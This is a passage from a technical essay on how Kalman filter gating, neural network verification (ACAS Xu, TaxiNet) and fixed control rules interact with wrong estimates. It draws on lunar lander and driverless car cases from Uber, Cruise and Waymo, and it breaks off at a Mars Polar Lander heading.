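A monitor that examines only accepted readings also underestimates the spread of the innovations, because the gate has already removed the largest ones. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) proves that this happens even when every assumption behind the filter holds.

Repeated errors do even more harm, because the filter treats the errors in successive readings as independent. Suppose the boat is moored, so uncertainty about its position does not grow between readings, and ten consecutive readings are 2 m too far upstream. The filter's estimate ends up 1.95 m off, with a reported standard deviation of 0.16 m. If the satellite signal then returns with a correct position, also with a stated variance of 0.25 m², the innovation is 1.95 m and the score is 13.9, so the gate rejects the correct reading.

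USAFA ECE's notes describe the same effect in satellite navigation. Once one faulty satellite has corrupted the estimate, readings from healthy satellites also start to look wrong. The notes' solution is to run several filters in parallel, each leaving out one satellite, and check which one stays consistent. A vehicle that navigates by a single camera and a single network can't use this method because it has no redundant source to exclude.

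### A correct altimeter reading rejected

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, a lunar lander crashed after its software had discarded correct altitude readings. No learned model was involved. ispace (2023), the company that operated the lander, traced the loss to fixed code and to the simulations used to test it.

The lander began its descent from about 100 km. SpaceNews reports that the altitude calculated from its inertial measurements at first agreed with its laser rangefinder. The lander then passed over a cliff about 3 km high, the rim of a crater that Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies as Atlas. The rangefinder's altitude reading rose sharply, and correctly, because the ground had dropped away.

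The software rejected any altitude reading too far from the lander's own estimate, a rule ispace had included in case the sensor broke. Under this rule, the software classed the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 km up. Descending the rest of the way at that speed would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander kept sinking slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell.

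ispace's account does not give the rule's formula, but a rough calculation shows how hard such a jump would be for any innovation gate. A 3 km innovation passes the 99% limit only if $\sqrt{S}$ is at least 1.2 km. A filter whose altitude had just agreed with a laser would normally report a far smaller uncertainty. Loosening the threshold a little would therefore not have helped. The predicted measurement needed to include the terrain, or the software needed a way to start trusting the rangefinder again.

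ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The software on Ariane 5 had likewise never run against the rocket's real trajectory in a full simulation.

### Gates that allow recovery

An innovation shows that a reading and a prediction disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Several recent filters therefore avoid rejecting measurements permanently. In *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking* (2026), a drone that follows another drone relies on predictions alone when no measurement passes the gate. As it does so, the filter's stated variance grows, which widens the gate. After a set number of misses, the filter restarts the track from the next valid measurement. This restart would have helped the lunar lander, whose rangefinder was right, but if a false reading persisted,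 the restart would base the new estimate on it.

Another option is to weaken a suspicious reading instead of rejecting it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for a spacecraft that navigates by camera around another object. A neural network supplies estimates of rotation and direction of movement, and the filter enlarges their stated variance whenever they fail the 99% test:

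$$\tilde R = \max\!\left(1,\; \frac{\gamma}{\bar\gamma}\right) R$$

Here $\gamma$ is the reading's score and $\bar\gamma$ is the limit. Under this rule, no single reading can move the boat's estimate by more than about 2.9 m. A reading 50 m off would move it by only 0.65 m, but the reading 5 m off, which the ordinary gate blocked, would now move it by 2.85 m. The same spacecraft filter still uses a strict gate for individual features it tracks in the pictures, and its developers set that gate's limit by trial and error in simulation. The filter also skips the network's estimate when the software finds fewer than eight matching points between pictures.

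*Image-Domain Tilt Constrained Distributed Fusion for Maneuvering UAV Tracking* (2026), which tracks drones with several cameras, combines a soft limit at 99% with a hard limit at 99.9% and can accept doubtful readings with an enlarged variance. *FusionCore* (2026), a filter for ground robots, has a separate limit for each sensor, set at 99.9% for both satellite positions and positions from camera-based mapping. It notes that users of a popular alternative set a single threshold number, which can suit a three-number reading but be much too loose for a one-number reading.

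The quadrotor filter in *Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation* (2026) continuously adjusts how heavily it weights satellite positioning, based on recent innovations (the differences between measured and predicted values). This should help with sudden errors among tall buildings, but a drift slow enough to keep the innovations small would probably leave the weighting almost unchanged.

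NASA's practice also lets operators intervene. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a three-way setting for each type of measurement: apply the gate, reject all measurements, or force the filter to use them regardless of the gate. They also recommend keeping a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered, and a command that resets the stated variances without changing the estimate. These measures require someone to notice the problem in time, which is more realistic in orbit than in the last minutes of a landing.

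### How errors grow in a closed loop

A navigation error changes later sensor readings, because the vehicle steers by the estimate. Feedback often keeps such errors small. Suppose a boat steers along the middle of a channel 20 m wide, using a network's estimate of its distance from the centre line. If the estimate is always off by 2 m in the same direction, the boat settles 2 m from the centre line and stays there.

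The same loop can also make an error much worse. If the boat stayed near the middle on all its training trips, and the network's outputs default to zero beyond 6 m from the centre line, a boat 6 m out and pointing 2 degrees towards the bank would get no correction. At 5 metres a second, it would cover the remaining 4 m to the bank in 23 seconds. Test pictures from the training trips would hardly show the weakness, because almost none of them come from that part of the channel.

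If a network errs on one picture in 1,000 and its errors don't affect later pictures, it makes 0.2 errors on average over 200 pictures. In the worst case, the first error takes the vehicle to a place where every later output is wrong too, and the average rises to about 19. The average then grows roughly with the square of the journey's length, at least while a first error remains unlikely.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* compares the same controllers with and without learned inputs. The researchers simulated a car following another car in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. When the controllers received true positions from the simulator, all 54 runs were safe. When two neural networks estimated the lane and the distance to the car ahead, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, the car hit the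 one in front or left its lane. The researchers deliberately chose severe rain and fog, so the result is not a failure rate for ordinary driving.

The researchers then added a step that infers, from each network output, a range of situations that could have produced it, and steers for the riskiest situation in that range. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and lengthened them by an average of only 2.8%. The benefit depended heavily on the steering controller. With the same networks and correction, one controller became safe in all 15 of its failed scenarios, another in 12 and the third in only 6. In the 12 runs that stayed unsafe, the true situation at some point lay outside the inferred range.

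### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

Software can prove some properties of a neural network in isolation. In ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, one well-known property is that the network must command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proving this does not show that the turn comes early enough, or that the network will not reverse it five seconds later.

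Reachability analysis accounts for the vehicle's movement. A forward analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes every state the system could reach from them. A backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and computes every state that could lead to them.

The designers of ACAS Xu originally calculated its advice as a very large table. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. The networks receive the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both speeds. Once a second, one of them outputs "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Fixed code chooses the network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

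Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an early version of these networks prevents collisions. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. Sensor errors and slow or disobedient pilots therefore cannot explain any unsafe behaviour found under these assumptions.

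They worked backwards from every possible near-collision, which they defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet (152 m) apart. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group they then repeated three steps:

1. Calculate exactly where both aircraft were one second earlier.
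2. Run the networks on those earlier states and discard any in which the advice would have been different.
3. Stop if no states remain, because the system cannot reach this group. Also stop if the aircraft are more than 18.5 km apart, where the system first switches on, because a complete path to a near-collision then exists.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a path that led to a near-collision. Bak and Tran replayed these paths on the original networks, without rounding, and near-collisions still occurred.

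In one case, an aircraft flying at 35 metres a second had already moved clear of a much faster intruder's path. When the two were 16.6 km apart, the system commanded a right turn and kept the aircraft turning until it was back in that path. After 54 seconds they were 77 m apart. Without the system, they would have missed each other. In another case, with a slower intruder, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network received two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause, which would place the fault in the interface between the fixed code and the network. They did not analyse the original table, so the cases do not show how many of the failures came from replacing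 it with networks.

Some of the other near-collisions were due more to the system's limits than to bad advice. In one, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. So Bak and Tran tried faster aircraft. They proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe at speeds between 305 and 366 metres a second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They found another near-collision in the original networks at 294 metres a second, just below those speeds. The proof covers only the rounded version, and it checks the distance between the aircraft once a second. Bak and Tran suggest that a real aircraft could fly with the rounding step, with a small loss in performance.

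Random testing found far fewer of these cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, or one near-collision in about 21 million encounters. All the near-collisions found at random involved slow aircraft. At equal height, the fastest was flying at 138 metres a second, whereas the backward search found a case at 269. Earlier evaluations of the networks also used 1.5 million simulations, but with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. They compared how often near-collisions occur with and without the system. A system can do well on that comparison and still cause some near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

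### Steering along a runway with TaxiNet

ACAS Xu's networks receive a handful of numbers, each with a known range. A camera image is much harder to analyse, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels count as pictures of a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, addressed this problem for a network usually called TaxiNet. From images taken by a camera on an aircraft's wing, it estimates the distance $\hat p$ from the runway's centre line and the heading error $\hat\theta$. A fixed rule turns both into a steering angle:

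$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

Katz and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to produce a runway image for any position and heading. Two further inputs account for variation between images taken from the same position, such as whether a painted dash is in view. The researchers then joined the generator to TaxiNet. The combined network has only four inputs, each with a definite range, and existing tools can analyse it.

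They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause. From these limits and the aircraft's equations of motion, they worked out which cells it could reach next. The largest possible position after a time step $\Delta t$, for example, is

$$p_{\max} + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta_{\max}$$

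where $v$ is the taxiing speed of 5 metres a second. Repeating the calculation gives a region that contains every possible path. The region is somewhat too large, because the aircraft counts as able to reach a whole cell even if it can reach only a corner of it.

The analysis guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 m of the centre line, from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. It could not guarantee this for an aircraft that starts near the edge pointing outwards, where there is probably too little room to turn. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of possible states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre, and the aircraft then stays there.

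These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200 m stretch of one runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. They checked how closely the generator could reproduce each training image and found mostly small differences, but that check does not cover images unlike the training data. The images TaxiNet received were also only 8 by 16 pixels, in grey. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the colour originals were 200 by 360 pixels, so the input shrank from 216,000 numbers to 128. NASA has instead analysed runway tracking statistically, which yields probabilities rather than guarantees.

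### Larger closed-loop proofs

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extended this kind of proof to a harder task, braking a car for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. The analysis covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells. The 2024 study had left 38% of these cells undecided.

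Akinwande and colleagues first searched each cell for crashes by simulation. For the remaining cells they combined forward and backward analysis, dividing the problem more finely where the first attempt was inconclusive. With the earlier study's image generator, this decided every cell:

| Version of the braking task | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, 2024 study | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
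| Grey images, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour images, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

According to the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car by 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 m to stop from top speed. In about 32% of the area covered, even immediate full braking would come too late. Most of the crashes were therefore unavoidable with any controller.

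Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the team had not yet analysed. The main obstacle is computing time. The grey version took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, most of it for the last fifth of the cells. The team estimates that the full colour version would take about 3,600 hours.

For the colour images, the team replaced the earlier generator with one whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, whereas those in Katz and colleagues' generator have no direct physical meaning. This lets researchers specify the range of conditions a proof covers. The new generator also reproduced unseen images more faithfully, with less than a hundredth as many internal numbers. But it was trained on simulated images, and no proof connects it to a real camera.

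More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. In about ten hours of computing, the team proved 120 cells safe with a simple distance-estimating network whose average error was 0.38 m, but only 10 with the larger network from the original benchmark, whose average error was 0.17 m.

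## Learned predictions and fixed rules in driverless cars

Akinwande and colleagues could examine every cell of their braking task because they had the networks and the equations of motion. Outsiders have neither for the driverless cars on public roads, but US rules require the companies behind those cars to report their failures. These reports are the best public record of what control code does with a wrong or unexpected estimate.

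### Where the public record comes from

Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, under a standing order. On 23 January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. The public record does not show whether any part of the car was at fault.

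A company that finds a safety defect must also file a recall report describing the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. The remedy for software is usually an update, so a recall does not have to take any cars off the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, publishes the most detailed accounts, some with second-by-second logs.

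Companies write their own recall reports, and neither Waymo nor Cruise, its rival at the time, stated in theirs which parts of the software were learned.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

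The software tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label determined the object's goal. For instance, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still, so it counted as an obstacle only if it was already in the car's path. The software predicted where an object would go from its goal and its earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions.

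The labels for the pedestrian changed many times:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the next lane |
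| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Two positions a second apart would have been enough to show that the pedestrian was moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software treated her as a newly detected object each time it changed her label. Even when the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software assigned her the goal of travelling along the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

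At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and a second rule took effect. Uber classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because the test system sometimes detected dangers that didn't exist and might have braked violently for them. The delay had the same purpose as the boat's persistence rule and a similar drawback.

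If the danger remained when the second ended, the car braked within its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It did not brake hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

A rough calculation shows how much each rule mattered. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $a$ its braking limit and $j$ the limit on how fast braking builds up. Full braking takes $t = a/j = 1.4$ seconds to reach, and the distance needed to stop is

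$$d = vt - \frac{jt^3}{6} + \frac{(v - jt^2/2)^2}{2a}$$

From 45 mph (20.1 metres a second), this comes to about 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label changed to "bicycle", would therefore have been just early enough for a normal stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was about 22 metres ahead, and braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 34 mph. So the bad predictions did more harm than the one-second delay. The build-up limit also mattered, because immediate braking with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

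The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's poor safety procedures and the pedestrian's decision to cross there. The record documents failures by the operator and in fixed code. The object labels were also wrong. Object classifiers in such cars are usually learned, but the investigators did not state whether a learned component produced these labels.

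Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a speed limit of 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber had removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, though only at speeds up to 25 mph. It also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

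### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from investigation reports Cruise had commissioned. The reports are heavily redacted in parts, and Koopman recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

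The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had pulled away side by side from a traffic light when the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A learned component correctly predicted that she would leave the Cruise car's lane before the car reached the crosswalk. But the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

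The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. For almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, their predicted paths had been consistent with a collision, but the Cruise software did not account for collisions between other road users. It then lost track of her, except for brief intervals. She landed in the Cruise car's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, far enough away that immediate braking would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, in response to an obstacle it had not identified, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

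The software then mislabelled the impact. It had been designed to choose between pulling over out of traffic and staying put, depending on where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. At that point it had been stationary for about a twentieth of a second, with the pedestrian underneath it.

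The car reached 7.7 mph. Its left front wheel then began to spin because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement. The wheel slip triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Human assistants in Arizona had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

Koopman identifies several reasons for the wrong label. At the moment of impact, the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser scanners, and the car was already tracking her only intermittently. A mapping error also helped start the pull-over. However, a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying them. The public record does not show whether a learned component or fixed code labelled the collision.

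Cruise had the pull-over rule because a car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard. San Francisco had also sharply criticised the company for stranded cars that blocked streets. Koopman argues that a brief wait for a human assistant is still justified after any detected collision, because it is so uncertain what has happened around and under the car. Waiting for remote help can also cause problems, as it did when Waymo cars stalled during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

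Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and updated the collision detection system. The company said the car would have stayed where it was with the update. Cruise also estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

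### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, explains that cars waiting for school buses sometimes drove on because of an old rule combined with a new prediction method. The rule was meant to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software determined that a waiting car might be impeding one, the car moved on. The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users'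 intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and the rule made the car proceed.

The rule had depended on the software rarely judging that a car was blocking a bus it was waiting for. Nobody needed to state this assumption while the old method was in use. The new method may well have been more accurate on average. Waymo did not state whether the new method was learned, though prediction methods of this kind usually are.

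The remedy gave waiting for a school bus priority over clearing the way for other vehicles. This should work even if the prediction is wrong again, as long as the software recognises the bus and its signals. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, soon after the broad release. The company decided on 30 October to issue an urgent update and finished installing it on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from the preceding weeks and no collisions.

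### School buses after the fix

Waymo considered the update sufficient. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 violations in the Austin school district by mid-January 2026, some of them after the update.

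One of these incidents had a different cause from the behaviour in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

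The car correctly stayed stopped until a person working remotely gave it the wrong answer, so the person made an error. But the control code also let that one-word answer override the stop. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. They have since looked into another incident, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

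In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

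Both statements are compatible with a partial fix. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period after the update was much longer. If 10 incidents had occurred in those two months and 15 in the next six, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved. NHTSA has kept the real total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation. As for Waymo's reply, the months since March include the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Austin's buses have cameras to do this. In Atlanta, where public schools recorded six violations, reports depend on people who happen to be watching, as Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

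### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed down and kept going.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, a car on a faster road may slow but not stop for a lane that it has detected as possibly impassable. The estimate was therefore good enough to act on, but the car responded wrongly. The public record does not describe the rule behind this response or show whether a learned component chose the response.

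Slowing down is the right response to most water on a road. The depth is hard to judge from the surface, and stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind. But the harm from driving into deep water and the harm from stopping needlessly are as unequal as they were for the boat's two mistakes, so even a moderate chance of deep water can justify stopping. Slowing down doesn't settle how deep the water is, so the car has to use the extra time to find out more or to turn off.

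On the day of the incident, Waymo made a first remedy by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may operate, without changing the estimate or the rule. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy. A restriction like this can take effect within hours, but it relies on forecasts and maps to show where the water will be.

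### Waymo and freeway construction zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to the report, this could happen because the software fails to recognise the zone or gives too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo said this happened because the cars failed to recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed these cases to wrong priorities "and/or" failed recognition, so the public record does not show how many cars made each error. It also does not show whether the parts that failed were learned.

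Suppose a car detects debris or a slow truck ahead, and a row of cones between the car and a lane that looks empty. If the code wrongly penalizes staying near the obstacle more than crossing the cones, the car will change lanes even though it has detected the obstacle and the cones correctly.

Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area events on another. Human drivers also misread roadworks, but each makes the mistake separately. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a layout, the next is likely to misread it too. As with Pai's airport signs, successive errors are not independent, but here they occur across a fleet.

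Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. The software update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The last change helps even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and made more remote assistance available. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

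### Wrong estimates, wrong rules and harmful combinations

Two questions help to sort these cases: whether a correct estimate would have prevented the failure with the rules unchanged, and whether a reasonable different rule would have prevented it with the estimate unchanged. If only one of these changes would have prevented the failure, the part it replaces was wrong and the other was sound. If either would have been enough, the failure came from the combination of the two.

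| Case | Correct estimate, same rule | Same estimate, better rule | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, closed ramps in Phoenix | Probably prevents it | Probably doesn't | Wrong estimate, sound rule |
| Waymo, flooded road | Changes nothing | Prevents it | Sound estimate, wrong rule |
| Uber, predicted path | Prevents it | Probably prevents it | Harmful combination |
| Cruise, pull-over | Prevents it | Prevents it | Harmful combination |
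| Waymo, school buses before the fix | Prevents it | Prevents it | Harmful combination |
| Waymo, cones in the Bay Area | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The Austin incident of 12 January does not fit the table well, because the wrong estimate came from a person.

The sorting depends on what counts as a reasonable rule. With hindsight, one can find a rule that would have prevented almost any accident, but the rule may be impractical. Cars that never moved after a bump, for example, would block streets all over the city. The Cruise case leaves room for disagreement. Cruise emphasised the inaccurate label, which suggests that the pull-over rule was sound but was applied to bad information. Koopman puts more weight on the decision to let a car move by itself after it had hit something it could not identify. Koopman's view is more convincing, because a rule for the moments just after a collision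 should not depend on an accurate label. Errors are especially likely then, when a person may be too close for the sensors to see.

The same reasoning applies to the other two combinations. Uber's engineers knew that labels could change, since the code had a procedure for it. But that procedure discarded the information that was most useful when the label was in doubt. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles took precedence over a legal duty to wait. In each case, developers could have found the weakness by deliberately feeding the control code wrong estimates, without waiting for the model to produce them.

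These cases also show that failures can happen in nominal conditions. Flooded roads and pedestrians trapped under a car are rare, but school buses run every school day. The violations began after Waymo changed its software, with no change to the buses.

### What the crash rates add

Waymo's overall crash record is good. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo examined 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025 (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers have an interest in the result, but differences this large are hard to explain by errors in the comparison alone.

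Such figures are weak evidence about the failures described above. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the school-bus defect, so the violations would not have appeared in crash statistics, although each one endangered children. Very rare failures can also be missing by chance. If an event never happens in 56.7 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 19 million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is within the range Cruise estimated for its own defect. Uber's record before Tempe also looked reassuring. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

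Koopman's more fundamental objection is that, if the school-bus violations were new in the autumn of 2025, different software drove the earlier miles, and those miles did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Waymo confirms that the behaviour was new. It appeared only with the August release, seven months after the data of Kusano and colleagues end.

Past miles are still useful evidence despite this objection. The 56.7 million miles span many software versions, and a consistently low crash rate across them is evidence that Waymo's process for developing and checking updates works well for common types of crash. It is much weaker evidence that the process works for situations that are rare or have special rules, because even a serious fault there barely changes the average crash rate.

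Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars broke the law around school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though he calls the estimate back-of-the-envelope. Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers from the start. A reader of Koopman's article asked whether worse behaviour in a few rare situations might be acceptable in exchange for many fewer deaths and injuries overall. It might be, if the safety benefit required accepting the worse behaviour. But Austin's schools had asked Waymo to stay off the roads only in the mornings and afternoons of school days, while children were using the buses, so the cars could have kept driving for the rest of the day.

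## Model outputs and engine commands

Propulsion code sometimes issues commands that it cannot reverse, so one wrong value at the wrong moment can destroy the vehicle. A lander cannot reattach a parachute it has released, and if its engines stop 40 metres above the ground, it has no time to restart them. By contrast, a driverless car that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle can speed up again a few seconds later.

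### States, triggers and latches

Propulsion code usually works through a sequence of states, each with its own rules for the engine. The example boat's code might have off, idle, drive and stopped states. A trigger is a condition, such as three high scores at short range, that moves the code to another state. An interlock blocks a command while some condition holds, and might keep the propeller disengaged while the boat is under tow. A limit caps a quantity such as engine speed. A latch is a flag that stays set after its trigger has ended. If the engine overheats, a latch can keep it off until a mechanic has checked it, even if it has already cooled.

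Errors matter more for triggers than for continuous control. If the boat steers by a bad position for a tenth of a second, the rudder twitches and the next reading corrects it. A trigger has to be true only once. If the code checks it $n$ times, and each check has an independent chance $p$ of being wrongly true, the chance of a false trigger is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a sensor is wrong once in 10,000 readings and is checked 100 times a second for one minute, it has a 45% chance of setting off the trigger by mistake. Requiring two wrong readings in a row cuts this to about 0.006%, provided the errors are independent. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had such a requirement, but its sensors' errors were not independent because they could last for several readings.

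### Mars Polar Lander

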